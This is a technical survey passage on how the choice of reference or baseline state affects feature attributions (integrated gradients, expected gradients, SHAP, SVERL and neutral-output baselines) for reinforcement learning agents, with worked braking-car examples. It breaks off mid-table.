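A zero vector has no obvious meaning as an action. Networks often receive actions as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the choice, so a row of all zeros means that no action was chosen, which is different from choosing to keep still. In the StarCraft benchmark, a living unit must choose "stop" to stay put, because only dead units can take the no-op. Li and colleagues' method still won more often than its rivals on the two hardest maps, so an agent can learn well from credits whose reference has no clear meaning.

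Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three substitutes for an absent teammate:

- a no-op
- a random action
- the action of another, randomly chosen player

They used Shapley values to explain a team's reward over whole episodes, not single decisions. In Harvest, one of their games, six agents collect apples and must avoid stripping a tree bare, because a bare tree stops producing apples.

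Using a no-op instead of another player's action as the reference changed an agent's measured contribution by 73.1 reward units on average, while using a random action instead of another player's action changed it by only 20.5. If the no-op difference has the same sign for all six agents, it totals about 439 units, nearly all of the roughly 450 the team earned.

Heuillet and colleagues considered the no-op the most faithful substitute "in that context". They argue that agents moving at random disturb one game by destroying trees and the other by running into the map's borders, and that these losses lower everyone's contributions.

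Completeness casts doubt on this argument. Exact Shapley values add up to the reward of the full team minus the reward of a team of only substitutes. The full team has no substitutes, so its reward is the same under all three methods. If contributions are lower overall with random substitutes, a team of random agents must earn more than a team of idle ones, perhaps because it picks some apples by accident. The no-op may still be the better choice, but not because random agents do more harm than good.

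The three substitutes also serve different purposes. Comparing an agent's action with a no-op shows what the team gains when the agent works instead of standing idle. Comparing it with another player's action shows whether the agent is better than a colleague in its place. A manager needs the first comparison to decide whether to hire someone and the second to decide whom to hire.

With the no-op as the reference, Heuillet and colleagues found that Agent 5, which did little except wander around, had a contribution close to zero. They checked this result by removing the agent from the map. The team's reward stayed at about 450, and the other agents' contributions hardly changed. This supports the no-op in an easy case. An idle teammate still takes up space, so removing an agent that stands in a narrow passage could have a very different effect from making it idle.

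### When doing nothing is a drastic act

How harmless a no-op is depends on the situation. Standing still in an orchard is fairly harmless, but a hovering drone that receives zero thrust falls almost 5 m in the first second, and a car that keeps travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 60 m away hits it after three seconds. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing on a highway probably ends in a crash, and *Low impact agency* (2023) gives the example of a car about to enter a curve.

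Such a reference can hide the differences that matter. Suppose the car's Q-values are −2 for braking, −5 for swerving and −100 for holding its speed. Braking is better than holding speed by 98 and swerving by 95, so both look like excellent decisions for nearly the same reason. But the difference of 3 between braking and swerving decides what the car does.

The designer also has to define what "doing nothing" means. For the drone, it could mean zero thrust, the thrust needed to hover or a repeat of the last command. The crane agent has no no-op because it must always either accelerate or brake, though at top speed its signal to accelerate just keeps the trolley moving. Zeros in an input can also have drastic effects. In one of the physical simulations that *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains, zero permeability blocks the flow of fluid.

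Some agents have a sensible no-op. Małota, Koperek and Funika (2023), in *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management*, used integrated gradients on agents that add or remove virtual machines, or do nothing. In one case, an agent removed a large machine although the processors were busy and jobs were waiting. Integrated gradients attributed this decision to processor use. But Małota and colleagues don't state their reference, so a reader can't tell whether the comparison is with an idle system or an ordinary one. Comparing the removal with doing nothing would at least make the alternative clear. Even so, doing nothing when the system is overloaded is also a decision, because it lets the queue grow.

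A reference action does not replace a reference state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures the side effects of an action a in state s as a single number, Q(s, a) − Q(s, no action). To find out which parts of the observation produce that number, a user still needs a second state to compare with s.

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. If a car's default were to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance, for example, the default would also brake for a slow car ahead, so comparing the car's behavior with it wouldn't explain the braking.

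## Does averaging over many reference states remove the choice?

A user who cannot justify any single reference state can compute attributions from many of them and average the results. The user then no longer has to pick one state, but still has to decide which states to include and how much weight to give each. Using a single reference is the special case in which one state has all the weight. Some researchers nevertheless treat averaging as a way to avoid the choice. *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, for example, describes it as a method that "avoids this selection of a baseline value".

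### Expected gradients

The averaged form of integrated gradients is called expected gradients. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced it for use during training, when developers reward a network for having attributions with certain properties and therefore need to compute them quickly. If D is the reference distribution, the attribution of entry i is

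EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where the average runs over references x′ from D and over positions α between 0 and 1. Computing a full path for every reference would be slow, so the algorithm samples both at once, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains:

1. Draw a reference x′ from D.
2. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
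4. Multiply each entry of the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Repeat this k times and average the results.

The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over D, but only approximately when k is finite, and they converge more slowly than integrated gradients from one reference. In the earlier braking example, averaging over the data attributed 0.45 to the presence of a car. A single draw attributes 0 to it if the reference contains a car, and between 0.8 and 1 if it doesn't. After 500 draws, the standard error is still 0.02, and reducing it to 0.002 takes 50,000 draws.

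Averaging over many references reduces a problem with using just one, which is that an input equal to its reference value gets no credit. For example, a relative speed of 0 gets no credit against a zero reference, but it can get credit against all the references in which the speeds differ.

### Contributions that cancel

Those credits can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent's braking rises by 0.02 for every metre per second of its own speed, and it is travelling at 20 m/s. It travels at 10 m/s in half of the reference states and at 30 m/s in the other half. Speed's attribution is +0.2 against each slow reference and −0.2 against each fast one, so the average is 0, and a reader would conclude that speed doesn't matter.

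When the output is linear in the inputs, expected gradients gives the same attributions as integrated gradients from the average observation. A feature at its average value then gets no credit under either method.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends computing the attributions for each reference separately and treats their average as only one way to summarise them. In the speed example, a user could report +0.2 compared with slower driving and −0.2 compared with faster driving. The paper also argues that users should choose the reference distribution to pose a particular contrast question, instead of treating it as a technical setting.

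Averaging over reference states can mean comparing a decision with an output the agent never produces. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why the output is F(x) rather than the average output, and points out that there may be no input that produces this average. For example, an agent that brakes fully in half of its states and not at all in the rest has an average braking of 0.5, which it never applies. Using only references with a neutral output would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide which output is neutral.

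### Which states belong in the average?

For a classifier, the training data are an obvious choice because they are a fixed collection. An agent that learns by reinforcement produces its own data, which change as it improves. Many learning algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer, so the buffer includes states that only earlier, worse versions of the agent reached. An agent that learned by imitation has a fixed training set, but it records the states the expert reached. Random states cover every value evenly, but they include combinations that never occur. The visitation distribution weights each state by how often the final policy reaches it.

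The braking rule b = p(1 − d) shows how much this matters. The agent again brakes at 0.8 for a car 20 m ahead. The traffic figures below are invented. Empty slots hold zeros except in the random states, where the gap entry is random too.

| Reference states | No car ahead | Average gap if there is a car | Presence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's recordings | 40% | 70 m | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Replay buffer | 30% | 20 m | 0.27 | −0.03 |
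| Random states | 50% | 50 m | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Final policy, usual traffic | 50% | 50 m | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Final policy, light traffic | 90% | 50 m | 0.81 | −0.06 |

The policy is the same in every row. The expert keeps a long distance, so a gap of 20 m stands out as a reason to brake. Early versions of the agent tailgated, so the same gap is ordinary in the replay buffer. Average braking is 0.25 over both the random states and the final policy's usual states, but the two sets divide the remaining 0.55 differently because they fill in different values for the missing features.

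The last two rows differ only in the traffic. An operator who compared an explanation from the morning rush with one from the middle of the night might think that someone had changed the policy. A fixed set of reference states prevents this mistake. It also helps when the policy does change, because explanations of the old and new versions then differ only because the policies do. But after enough retraining, a fixed set describes situations that the new agent never gets into, and it no longer shows what is unusual for that agent.

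The visitation distribution is a good reference for explaining why an agent acted differently from usual, but a poor one for explaining its usual behavior. If an agent brakes fully in every state it visits, its braking in any one state equals the average, so there is no difference to explain.

### Should unknown features keep their correlations?

Shapley methods also require a choice about how to compute the output when only some features are known. The marginal approach keeps the known features at their observed values and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional approach averages the output over states that agree with the observation on the known features.

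Suppose an agent observes whether the car ahead has its brake lights on (x₁ = 1) and whether the traffic light is red (x₂ = 1). Its policy is F = x₁, so it brakes if the brake lights are on and ignores the traffic light. Each signal is on half the time, and the two agree in 90% of states. Both are on now.

| Known features | Average braking, marginal | Average braking, conditional |
|---|---|---|
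| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake lights | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic light | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for brake lights** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Credit for traffic light** | 0 | 0.2 |

The methods differ only in the third row. The conditional approach gives the traffic light credit for a decision it did not affect, because a red light makes it likely that the brake lights are on. Expected gradients gives it no credit, because the slope with respect to an ignored entry is zero everywhere.

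SHAP users often get marginal values without choosing them. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, says that the 2017 paper that popularised SHAP defined SHAP values as conditional but suggested approximating them with marginal ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools default to the marginal version.

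Even "marginal" can mean two things: taking all the unknown features from one recorded state, or drawing each from a different state. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice changes the total to be explained. Let F = x₁ · x₂, with half the data at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 over whole states, which leaves 0.5 to explain at (1, 1). If the two features are drawn separately, the average is 0.25, which leaves 0.75. Separate draws produce more impossible combinations, yet analysts in a study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues rated that version the clearest.

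### The case for marginal references

The marginal answer describes the program correctly. An engineer who sees a credit of 0.2 for the traffic light may expect the agent to brake differently if that sensor is disconnected, but it won't. The error is most serious in an audit. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that must not use a certain feature, for reasons of fairness, and doesn't use it. Conditional values can still give that feature a large attribution and make the model look unfair. They also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the conditional method gave credit to the unused ones.

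In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) traces the disagreement to what each method assumes when causal information is missing, and concludes that the conditional approach is unsound.

Averaging over recorded states also has a practical problem. If every value in an observation is unique, no other recorded state matches it on even one feature. The first feature to become known then identifies the state completely and receives the whole difference, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same credit, whatever the policy does. This would be the normal case for a driving agent, because speeds and distances are rarely exactly equal. The software can accept similar states instead of identical ones, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions depend on how similar the states have to be, and they know of no clear rule for setting this threshold.

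### The case for conditional references

Now suppose that the brake lights and the traffic light always agree. One policy depends only on the brake lights and another depends only on the traffic light. The two policies make the same decision in every state that occurs, but marginal values give all the credit to the brake lights under the first and to the traffic light under the second. This difference comes entirely from states that never occur. Conditional values give each signal 0.25 under both policies.

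Marginal draws from a table of vehicles produce many states that never occur, including the car on top of the agent, and training does not prepare a network for them. Beechey and colleagues argue that a change in behaviour has no clear interpretation if one of the states being compared is undefined. They also doubt that the main advantage of marginal values matters much in practice, because most trained networks use every feature to some extent, so few features have a true contribution of zero.

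But the difference between the two policies becomes real when the traffic light breaks. Predicting what will happen when an input fails or the environment changes requires the marginal answer, including its impossible states, while learning what information the agent's decisions reflect in its normal environment requires the conditional one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where one approach worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) also treats the choice as depending on purpose, and uses marginal replacement by default.

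Researchers have not agreed on this compromise. Sarpong and Commey cite one group that recommends marginal values for almost every use and another that recommends conditional values for managing risk.

Switching from one to the other doesn't make rankings of correlated features dependable either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) takes a proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and extends it to conditional values. Its simulations are weaker evidence on this point because they used a mode of the SHAP software that doesn't compute exact conditional values.

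### SVERL: a policy that knows less

Beechey and colleagues developed the conditional approach for agents and called it SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). A policy specifies what to do only when the agent has a complete observation, but applying the Shapley formula requires a policy for every set C of known features.

One could train a new agent that observes only C. Beechey and colleagues reject this because training may not converge when important features are hidden. Even if it does, the new agent solves a different problem. If the original agent drives badly, a well-trained agent with fewer inputs reveals little about how the original would have driven. They also reject replacing the hidden features with placeholder values, because the agent never learned to interpret them.

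Instead, they average what the original policy does in all the states that fit the known features:

μ(s_C, a) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(s′, a).

Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s′. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the conditional steady-state distribution, which is how often the agent is in s′ among the times it observes the values s_C. The sum leaves out states in which the episode has ended.

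Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy using only C comes closer to the original in average squared error. To see why, let m and V be the mean and variance of π(s′, a) over the states that match the known values. A policy that assigns probability g to the action has an average squared error of V + (m − g)² over those states, which is smallest when g = m.

The policy μ is better understood as the forecast of an observer who knows the agent's habits but sees only some of its inputs. Although μ is closest to the original policy, it isn't a realistic account of an agent that lacks information. Suppose an agent accelerates when it sees that a side road is clear and brakes when it sees a car coming, and both cases are equally common. If a hedge hides the road, μ accelerates half the time, whereas a sensible driver would slow down.

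### The road-sign example

Beechey and colleagues illustrate SVERL with a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. It makes half of its decisions in each state.

The table shows the probability of turning right at the first junction. The middle column is for a vehicle that follows the arrow if visible and otherwise chooses at random. The last column uses SVERL's average over the visited states.

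| Known features | Vehicle that relies on the arrow | SVERL |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for direction** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Credit for distance** | 0 | 0.25 |

On this route, a distance of 10 miles occurs only where the vehicle turns right, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. SVERL therefore splits the credit evenly. The left turn at the second junction gets the same values.

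The even split would remain if the vehicle's software read only the arrow. It would disappear if the vehicle began to drive other routes, where 10-mile signs point left as often as right. The distance would then predict nothing, and direction would get the full 0.5, even though the software, the sign and the turn had not changed.

### Is knowing nothing neutral?

When no features are known, μ is the agent's average behaviour over all the states it visits, and SVERL uses this as its reference. This has an advantage over using an average observation because it averages only decisions made in states that occur.

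In the road-sign example, this reference looks neutral only because the route has one left turn and one right turn, so the reference turns either way with equal probability. If nine turns in ten were to the right, it would turn right with probability 0.9. The difference in probability left to explain would be 0.1 for a right turn and 0.9 for a left turn. That is reasonable if the user wants to know what made this turn different from the usual one.

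Using the agent's average behaviour as the reference is less reasonable if that behaviour is the problem. If an agent drives too fast almost everywhere, its reference already includes speeding, so SVERL has almost nothing to explain when the agent speeds again. The average may also include actions that are impossible in the current state. When Beechey and colleagues calculate the reward expected under partial knowledge, they set the probabilities of such actions to zero and rescale the rest.

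Another of their examples shows that a reference of this kind, unlike padded zeros, can give credit to an empty feature. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the board marks unused rows with a special "empty" value. At the start, SVERL gives the empty bottom row large positive credit for the agent's first guess. The later states that the agent visits have that row filled, so its emptiness identifies this as the first move. A reference with the same row empty would have given it no credit.

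### Approximating SVERL

The exact calculation covers all 2ⁿ sets of n features and averages over the state space for each one. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces it with two trained networks. The first estimates the policy under partial knowledge, and the second estimates the Shapley values directly. The first network receives placeholders for unknown features. Using them is consistent with the objection to placeholders in SVERL, because the network is trained with them throughout and learns what they mean.

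Beechey and Şimşek checked their results against exact values on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They then enlarged the game to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no upward trend as the game grew. Nobody can compute exact values for games of that size, so these figures show that training settles after a manageable number of updates, but not that the explanations are accurate. In another test on the small game, they replaced the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state at each update, which halved the total training time and removed the errors that the first network had passed on.

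Their experiments also showed that estimates of the partial-knowledge policy were more accurate with states collected under the final policy than with states from a replay buffer. Reweighting the buffer reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The weights compare how likely the old and new policies were to take the recorded action, not how often each policy reaches the state, and no weighting can add states that the buffer lacks.

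Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks alongside the policy to follow an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped when the agent's performance rose sharply, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. An explanation is therefore most likely to be out of date when the agent is changing fastest, which is when a developer may most want to know what it has learned.

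All these tests used discrete states. Beechey and Şimşek call continuous states a key challenge, because a buffer covers a large continuous space only sparsely. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same shortage of matching states. A learned model of the visited states could fill the gaps, but the explanation would then also depend on that model's predictions.

### Letting an algorithm weight the references

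Some methods try to set the weights without leaving the choice to the user. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use each reference to rank an image's pixels by importance, then mask the pixels in that order until the classifier's score halves. References that need fewer masked pixels get more weight. Compared with equal weights, this improved results on a deletion test by 19 to 36% across seven image classifiers and took about 5.7 times as long.

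The deletion test also masks pixels and measures the drop in score, so it favours weights chosen in nearly the same way. A second measure, overlap with objects that people had outlined, improved by 6 to 19%. More basically, masking requires a "neutral" value for the masked pixels, so the method needs a neutral input to rate the references. Halving an agent's output may not make sense either. Half of a hard left turn is a gentler left turn, which is no closer to a state where the agent has no reason to steer.

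In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) build each reference by keeping a random group of the observation's features and taking the rest from a default input, which the user still has to supply.

Most of Liu and colleagues' tests used images. The exception was a small grid world, where the method ranked contributions more accurately than random, zero or average references did. But that test measured how much each time step of an episode contributed to the reward. They did not test whether the method identifies which entries of an observation led an agent to act.

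## Should neutrality be defined by the decision instead of the observation?

Zeros, averages, empty roads and start states all define neutrality by the observation, so the agent's output for them may not be neutral. The alternative is to choose a neutral output first and accept any input that produces it. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients partly does this, since it recommends an input whose output is near zero. Later authors have tried to work out which output is neutral for a given task, and which of the many inputs that produce it should be the reference.

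### From missing information to a decision threshold

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines a neutral output as the threshold at which the model's user would change their decision. If a bank refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds 30%, then 30% is neutral, and the attributions explain what moved an applicant's predicted risk away from 30%. Another bank using the same model with a threshold of 20% would get different explanations. This is deliberate, because the reference is supposed to depend on how people use the model.

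However, many inputs can produce the neutral output. For a weighted sum of two continuous features, these inputs form a line. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by requiring every feature to be at the same percentile, counted in the direction that raises the output. If debt raises the predicted risk and income lowers it, one candidate combines the 60th percentile of debt with the 40th percentile of income. As the percentile goes from 0 to 100, the output of a simple one-layer model rises continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must equal the neutral value at some percentile.

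The proof requires continuous features, and a presence flag isn't continuous. The earlier braking rule, b = p(1 − d), shows the problem when half of the recorded slots are empty and filled with zeros. Below the 50th percentile, the flag p is 0 and the car doesn't brake. Above it, p is 1, but the gap d comes from the lower half of its distribution, which consists of the zeros from empty slots. The candidate reference therefore jumps from an empty road to a car touching the bumper, so braking jumps from 0 to 1 and no candidate produces a level in between.

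For networks with several layers, Izzo and colleagues apply the search backwards from layer to layer, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card defaults. As they removed features, only the neutral reference brought the classifier's confidence steadily down to zero. But if removing a feature means replacing it with its reference value, reaching zero follows from the definition, because an output of 0.5 expresses no confidence either way. In a second test, they retrained the classifier without the highest-ranked features. Averaging over the data gave the best ranking on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral reference did so on the credit card records.

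### The nearest point on the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches. With two classes, both have a probability of 0.5 there. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (March 2025) requires the reference to be the closest point to the observation that lies both on this boundary and within the data. This choice is meant to stop the path between the reference and the observation from crossing the boundary a second time, which would mix in gradients from an unrelated part of the boundary.

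The paper's search algorithm starts at an observation and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking larger steps when the probability is further from 0.5. If it overshoots the boundary, it turns towards an example of the observation's class, and it stops when the probability is 0.5. The user repeats the search to collect boundary points and picks the one closest to the observation. On synthetic data, the closest point gave only positive attributions, while a more distant boundary point gave both positive and negative ones. Both points are neutral, so requiring a neutral output doesn't determine even the signs of the attributions.

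The paper treats all-positive attributions as an advantage, but they can hide a reason against the decision. Suppose an agent brakes if its score, 2c + s, is above 0, where c is the closeness of the car ahead and s is the agent's speed, both standardised. The table gives the attributions of closeness and speed, in that order, for two observations with a score of 3.

| Observation | From the average observation | From the nearest boundary point |
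|---|---|---|
| Very close car, slow agent (c = 2, s = −1) | 4 and −1 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| Fairly close car, fast agent (c = 0.5, s = 2) | 1 and 2 | 2.4 and 0.6 |

Both references have a score of 0, so both are neutral. The shortest path to a straight boundary has the same direction for every observation, so the attributions are always proportional to the squared weights, 4 and 1. In the first row, the agent's low speed is a reason not to brake, yet speed gets positive credit for braking. The second row gets the same explanation, although speed contributes most of the score there compared with an average situation. With a curved boundary the shares would vary, but the result would still depend on how the user measures distance, because changing the units of speed can change which boundary point is closest.

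### No preference between classes

With more than two classes, a neutral output could be one that gives every class the same probability. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that zeros and noise look uninformative to people, and averages are uninformative relative to the data, but any of these inputs may still be informative to the model. Tan therefore looks for the input that gives the model's prediction the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when all classes are equally likely.

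Tan tested this on small artificial tables whose relevant features were known. The attributions were most accurate when the reference was close to the input of highest entropy. Tan also found that this input lies far from zero for some networks but near zero for others, which may explain why zeros often work. Tan gave every feature the same reference value to keep the search manageable, but a shared value would make little sense for an observation that combines flags, speeds and distances.

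An input can also produce a neutral output without looking neutral. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) starts with the observed image and changes it step by step, aiming for equal probabilities for all classes or a tie between two chosen classes. In a simple version of the method, the prediction became much less certain while the image looked almost the same, which is the same problem as with the altered microscope picture.

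Martino and Tschiatschek reduce this problem by making the changes spatially smooth, which assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. A table of vehicles has no equivalent rule. The search may also fail to reach its target. For ResNet-50, an image network, the final predictions diverged from equal probabilities by 2.4 on average, on a scale where complete certainty scores about 6.9. That result was without the full method's limit on step size, and adding the limit tended to increase the divergence.

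Strong reasons can also cancel out. *CAFE* (2023) illustrates this with a network that outputs 1 if its two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so attributions for moving from one to the other add up to zero, although changing either input alone would change the output. Similarly, an agent may steer straight ahead because the road is clear, or because there is a lorry on each side. Someone who used the second state as a neutral reference would be comparing the agent's decision with one shaped by two strong, opposing reasons.

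### Hentschel's population of neutral inputs

If no single neutral input is clearly best, a user can average over many of them. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a working paper from the summer of 2026, develops this idea using recorded data. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the neutral output f₀. For a numerical prediction, Hentschel uses the average outcome, which is the best constant guess (by squared error) for someone who knows nothing about the case. For a classifier, he uses the average class probabilities.
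2. Define the neutral set as all inputs x for which f(x) = f₀.
3. Give each recorded input xᵢ a weight that depends on how far its output is from neutral. With rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀, the weight qᵢ is proportional to exp(−½(rᵢ/τ)²). The bandwidth τ determines how quickly the weights fall, and Hentschel suggests setting it to a low percentile of the absolute differences, such as the fifth.
4. Correct the weights so that the average output is exactly f₀.
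5. Compute integrated gradients from each recorded input, and average the results using the corrected weights.

The third step is necessary because hardly any recorded input has an output of exactly f₀. The weights, called kernel weights, favour inputs with nearly neutral outputs, but the outputs may still be a little too high or too low on average. If μ and σ² are the weighted mean and variance of the differences rᵢ, the corrected weights are

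wᵢ = qᵢ · [1 − μ(rᵢ − μ)/σ²].

For example, suppose three inputs have equal weights and differences of −0.1, 0 and 0.2. Their average difference is 0.033. The correction changes the weights to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, which makes the average difference zero. If the formula gives an input a negative weight, changing that weight to zero would make the average no longer neutral. Hentschel instead solves for the closest set of weights that are neutral and not negative.

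This is possible only if f₀ lies between the lowest and highest recorded outputs. When it doesn't, Hentschel advises against forcing a reference, since the failure is a sign that the model is poorly calibrated or that the data have changed. If the model has several outputs, f₀ must be a weighted average of the recorded output combinations.

Every reference in this method is a real observation, so none contains a half-present car or an undefined heading. But the path from a reference to the observation being explained can still pass through such states.

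### A wrong total and a wrong split

Hentschel's first test uses a function simple enough to solve by hand:

f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 2 and the average of x₂ is 0, so the neutral output is 2. At the average input (0, 0), however, the output is only 1. The neutral set is the curve x₂ = 2 − (x₁ − 1)², which misses the average input.

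Because the function is a sum of two separate parts, integrated gradients subtracts each part's value at the reference from its value at the observation. The table shows Hentschel's average attributions over a million inputs, and then the attributions for the single input (3, 0), whose output is 4. The row for all data uses expected gradients.

| Reference | Average for x₁ | Average for x₂ | x₁ at (3, 0) | x₂ at (3, 0) | Total at (3, 0) |
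|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral inputs | 0.44 | −0.44 | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

The average input gives what Hentschel considers the wrong total. The output of 4 is 2 above neutral, but the attributions add up to 3 because they start from an output of 1. Expected gradients gives the right total of 2 but, by his standard, splits it wrongly between x₁ and x₂. Neutral inputs tend to have a high x₂, averaging 0.44, because when x₁ is ordinary, the output reaches 2 only if x₂ is fairly high. The input (3, 0) has a lower x₂, so x₂ gets an attribution of −0.44.

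If the user has asked why the output differs from 2, it is reasonable to call a total wrong. The case against the expected gradients split is weaker. Expected gradients gives x₂ no credit at (3, 0) because 0 is x₂'s average value, which is a sensible answer for someone who wants to know what is unusual about this input. The split is wrong only if the neutral set is already the agreed comparison, which is still in dispute.

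Hentschel's method has a practical advantage in this example. Attributions from randomly drawn references vary less if the references all have neutral outputs. The variance is 7 for expected gradients and 1.83 for the neutral inputs, so expected gradients needs about 3.83 times as many references for the same precision. The advantage almost disappeared in a test on handwritten digits, where the median ratio of the variances was 1.08.

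A neutral output alone doesn't determine the split in the table. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, July 2026), a companion paper, applies the same idea to SHAP and compares two neutral references for the same function. A single artificial neutral point gives average attributions of 1.68 and −1.62, while a set of 101 recorded inputs gives 0.62 and −0.56. Both references have an output of 2, and both pairs add up to 0.06, but each attribution differs by more than 1 between the two references.

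Even two versions of the recorded neutral set give slightly different results. For a function of this form, SHAP and integrated gradients must give the same result from the same reference, yet x₂ averages −0.56 with the 101 inputs and −0.44 with the million-input sample. Hentschel stresses that his SHAP reference gives the same explanation every time because the method selects the inputs by a fixed rule, but he acknowledges that another training sample would provide different neutral inputs.

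On real tabular data, the choice of reference mattered less overall but still affected individual cases. Hentschel trained a network to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, and compared neutral references with expected gradients and with the average input. The overall rankings of features were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.995, but the most important feature differed for 17 to 20% of the houses. Any of these references could therefore be used to find what generally drives prices, but the explanation for a single house may depend on which one is used.

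### What would a neutral decision be for an agent?

Hentschel's papers deal with predictions and classifications, not policies. A policy has no correct outcomes to average, so applying his method to an agent requires another definition of a neutral decision. It also requires choosing carefully which number to explain.

An agent that chooses among separate actions usually converts its action scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change those probabilities. Scores of 1, 0 and 2 for accelerating, holding speed and braking therefore produce the same behaviour as 11, 10 and 12. A braking score of zero has no meaning on its own, and an attribution of the raw score can credit a feature that raises all three scores equally and so never affects the choice. Hentschel avoids this problem in classifiers by subtracting the average score,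 which turns both sets into 0, −1 and 1. A user can also explain the difference between two actions' scores, because the constant cancels.

Defining neutrality as **equal action probabilities** makes it depend on how the designer lists the actions, even though equal probabilities seem to express no preference. If the agent can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, a neutral agent brakes a third of the time. If the designer divides braking into gentle, medium and hard, a neutral agent brakes 60% of the time. A competent agent may also never give all its actions equal probability. If it always scores driving forward higher than reversing, no weighting of its recorded states can make the two average scores equal, so Hentschel's condition fails. For an agent, this failure may reflect good driving rather than a poorly calibrated model.

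If all Q-values are equal, the agent expects the same future reward whatever it does. This can happen on a quiet road, where small changes in speed hardly matter. It can also happen just before an unavoidable crash, when every action might have a Q-value of −100 and the decision is neutral even though the situation is disastrous. Because equality doesn't specify the level of the Q-values, it defines a neutral difference between two actions but not a neutral Q-value for a single action such as braking.

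A tie between two particular actions is easier to interpret. Hentschel describes this version for classifiers, using inputs where two classes tie for the highest score as the reference for explaining why a model chose one over the other. For an agent, the user could ask why it braked instead of swerving, and compare with recorded states where those two actions tied for the highest score. Each pair of actions needs its own set of states, so this doesn't provide a general-purpose neutral reference.

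**The agent's average decision** is the closest equivalent of Hentschel's neutral output, but it changes with the traffic, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Hentschel's paper on integrated gradients averages a classifier's probabilities, while his SHAP paper averages its centred scores. Suppose an agent's score for braking is 4 higher than the score for its only alternative in half of its states and 1 lower in the rest. Its braking probabilities are 98% and 27%, which average 63%. Averaging the score differences instead gives 1.5, which corresponds to a braking probability of 82%.

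An agent may also never make its average decision. For example, it might brake fully in half of its states and not at all in the rest. The average of 0.5 lies between the lowest and highest outputs, so the feasibility condition holds, but every recorded state is equally far from neutral. The method therefore gives all the states the same weight, which makes it identical to expected gradients.

**A zero command.** States with a zero command are often easy to find in the records. But as with zero braking on the empty road, the designer's choice of units and sign determines which command is zero, and that choice is unrelated to whether the agent has a reason to act.

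### Neutral braking

The braking rule shows how much the definition of neutrality matters. The recorded states are the same as before, and the agent again brakes at 0.8 for a car 20 m ahead. In the equal-probabilities case, b is the probability of braking when the agent chooses between two actions.

| Neutral decision | State that produces it | Presence | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average braking, 0.25 | Car at 75 m | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
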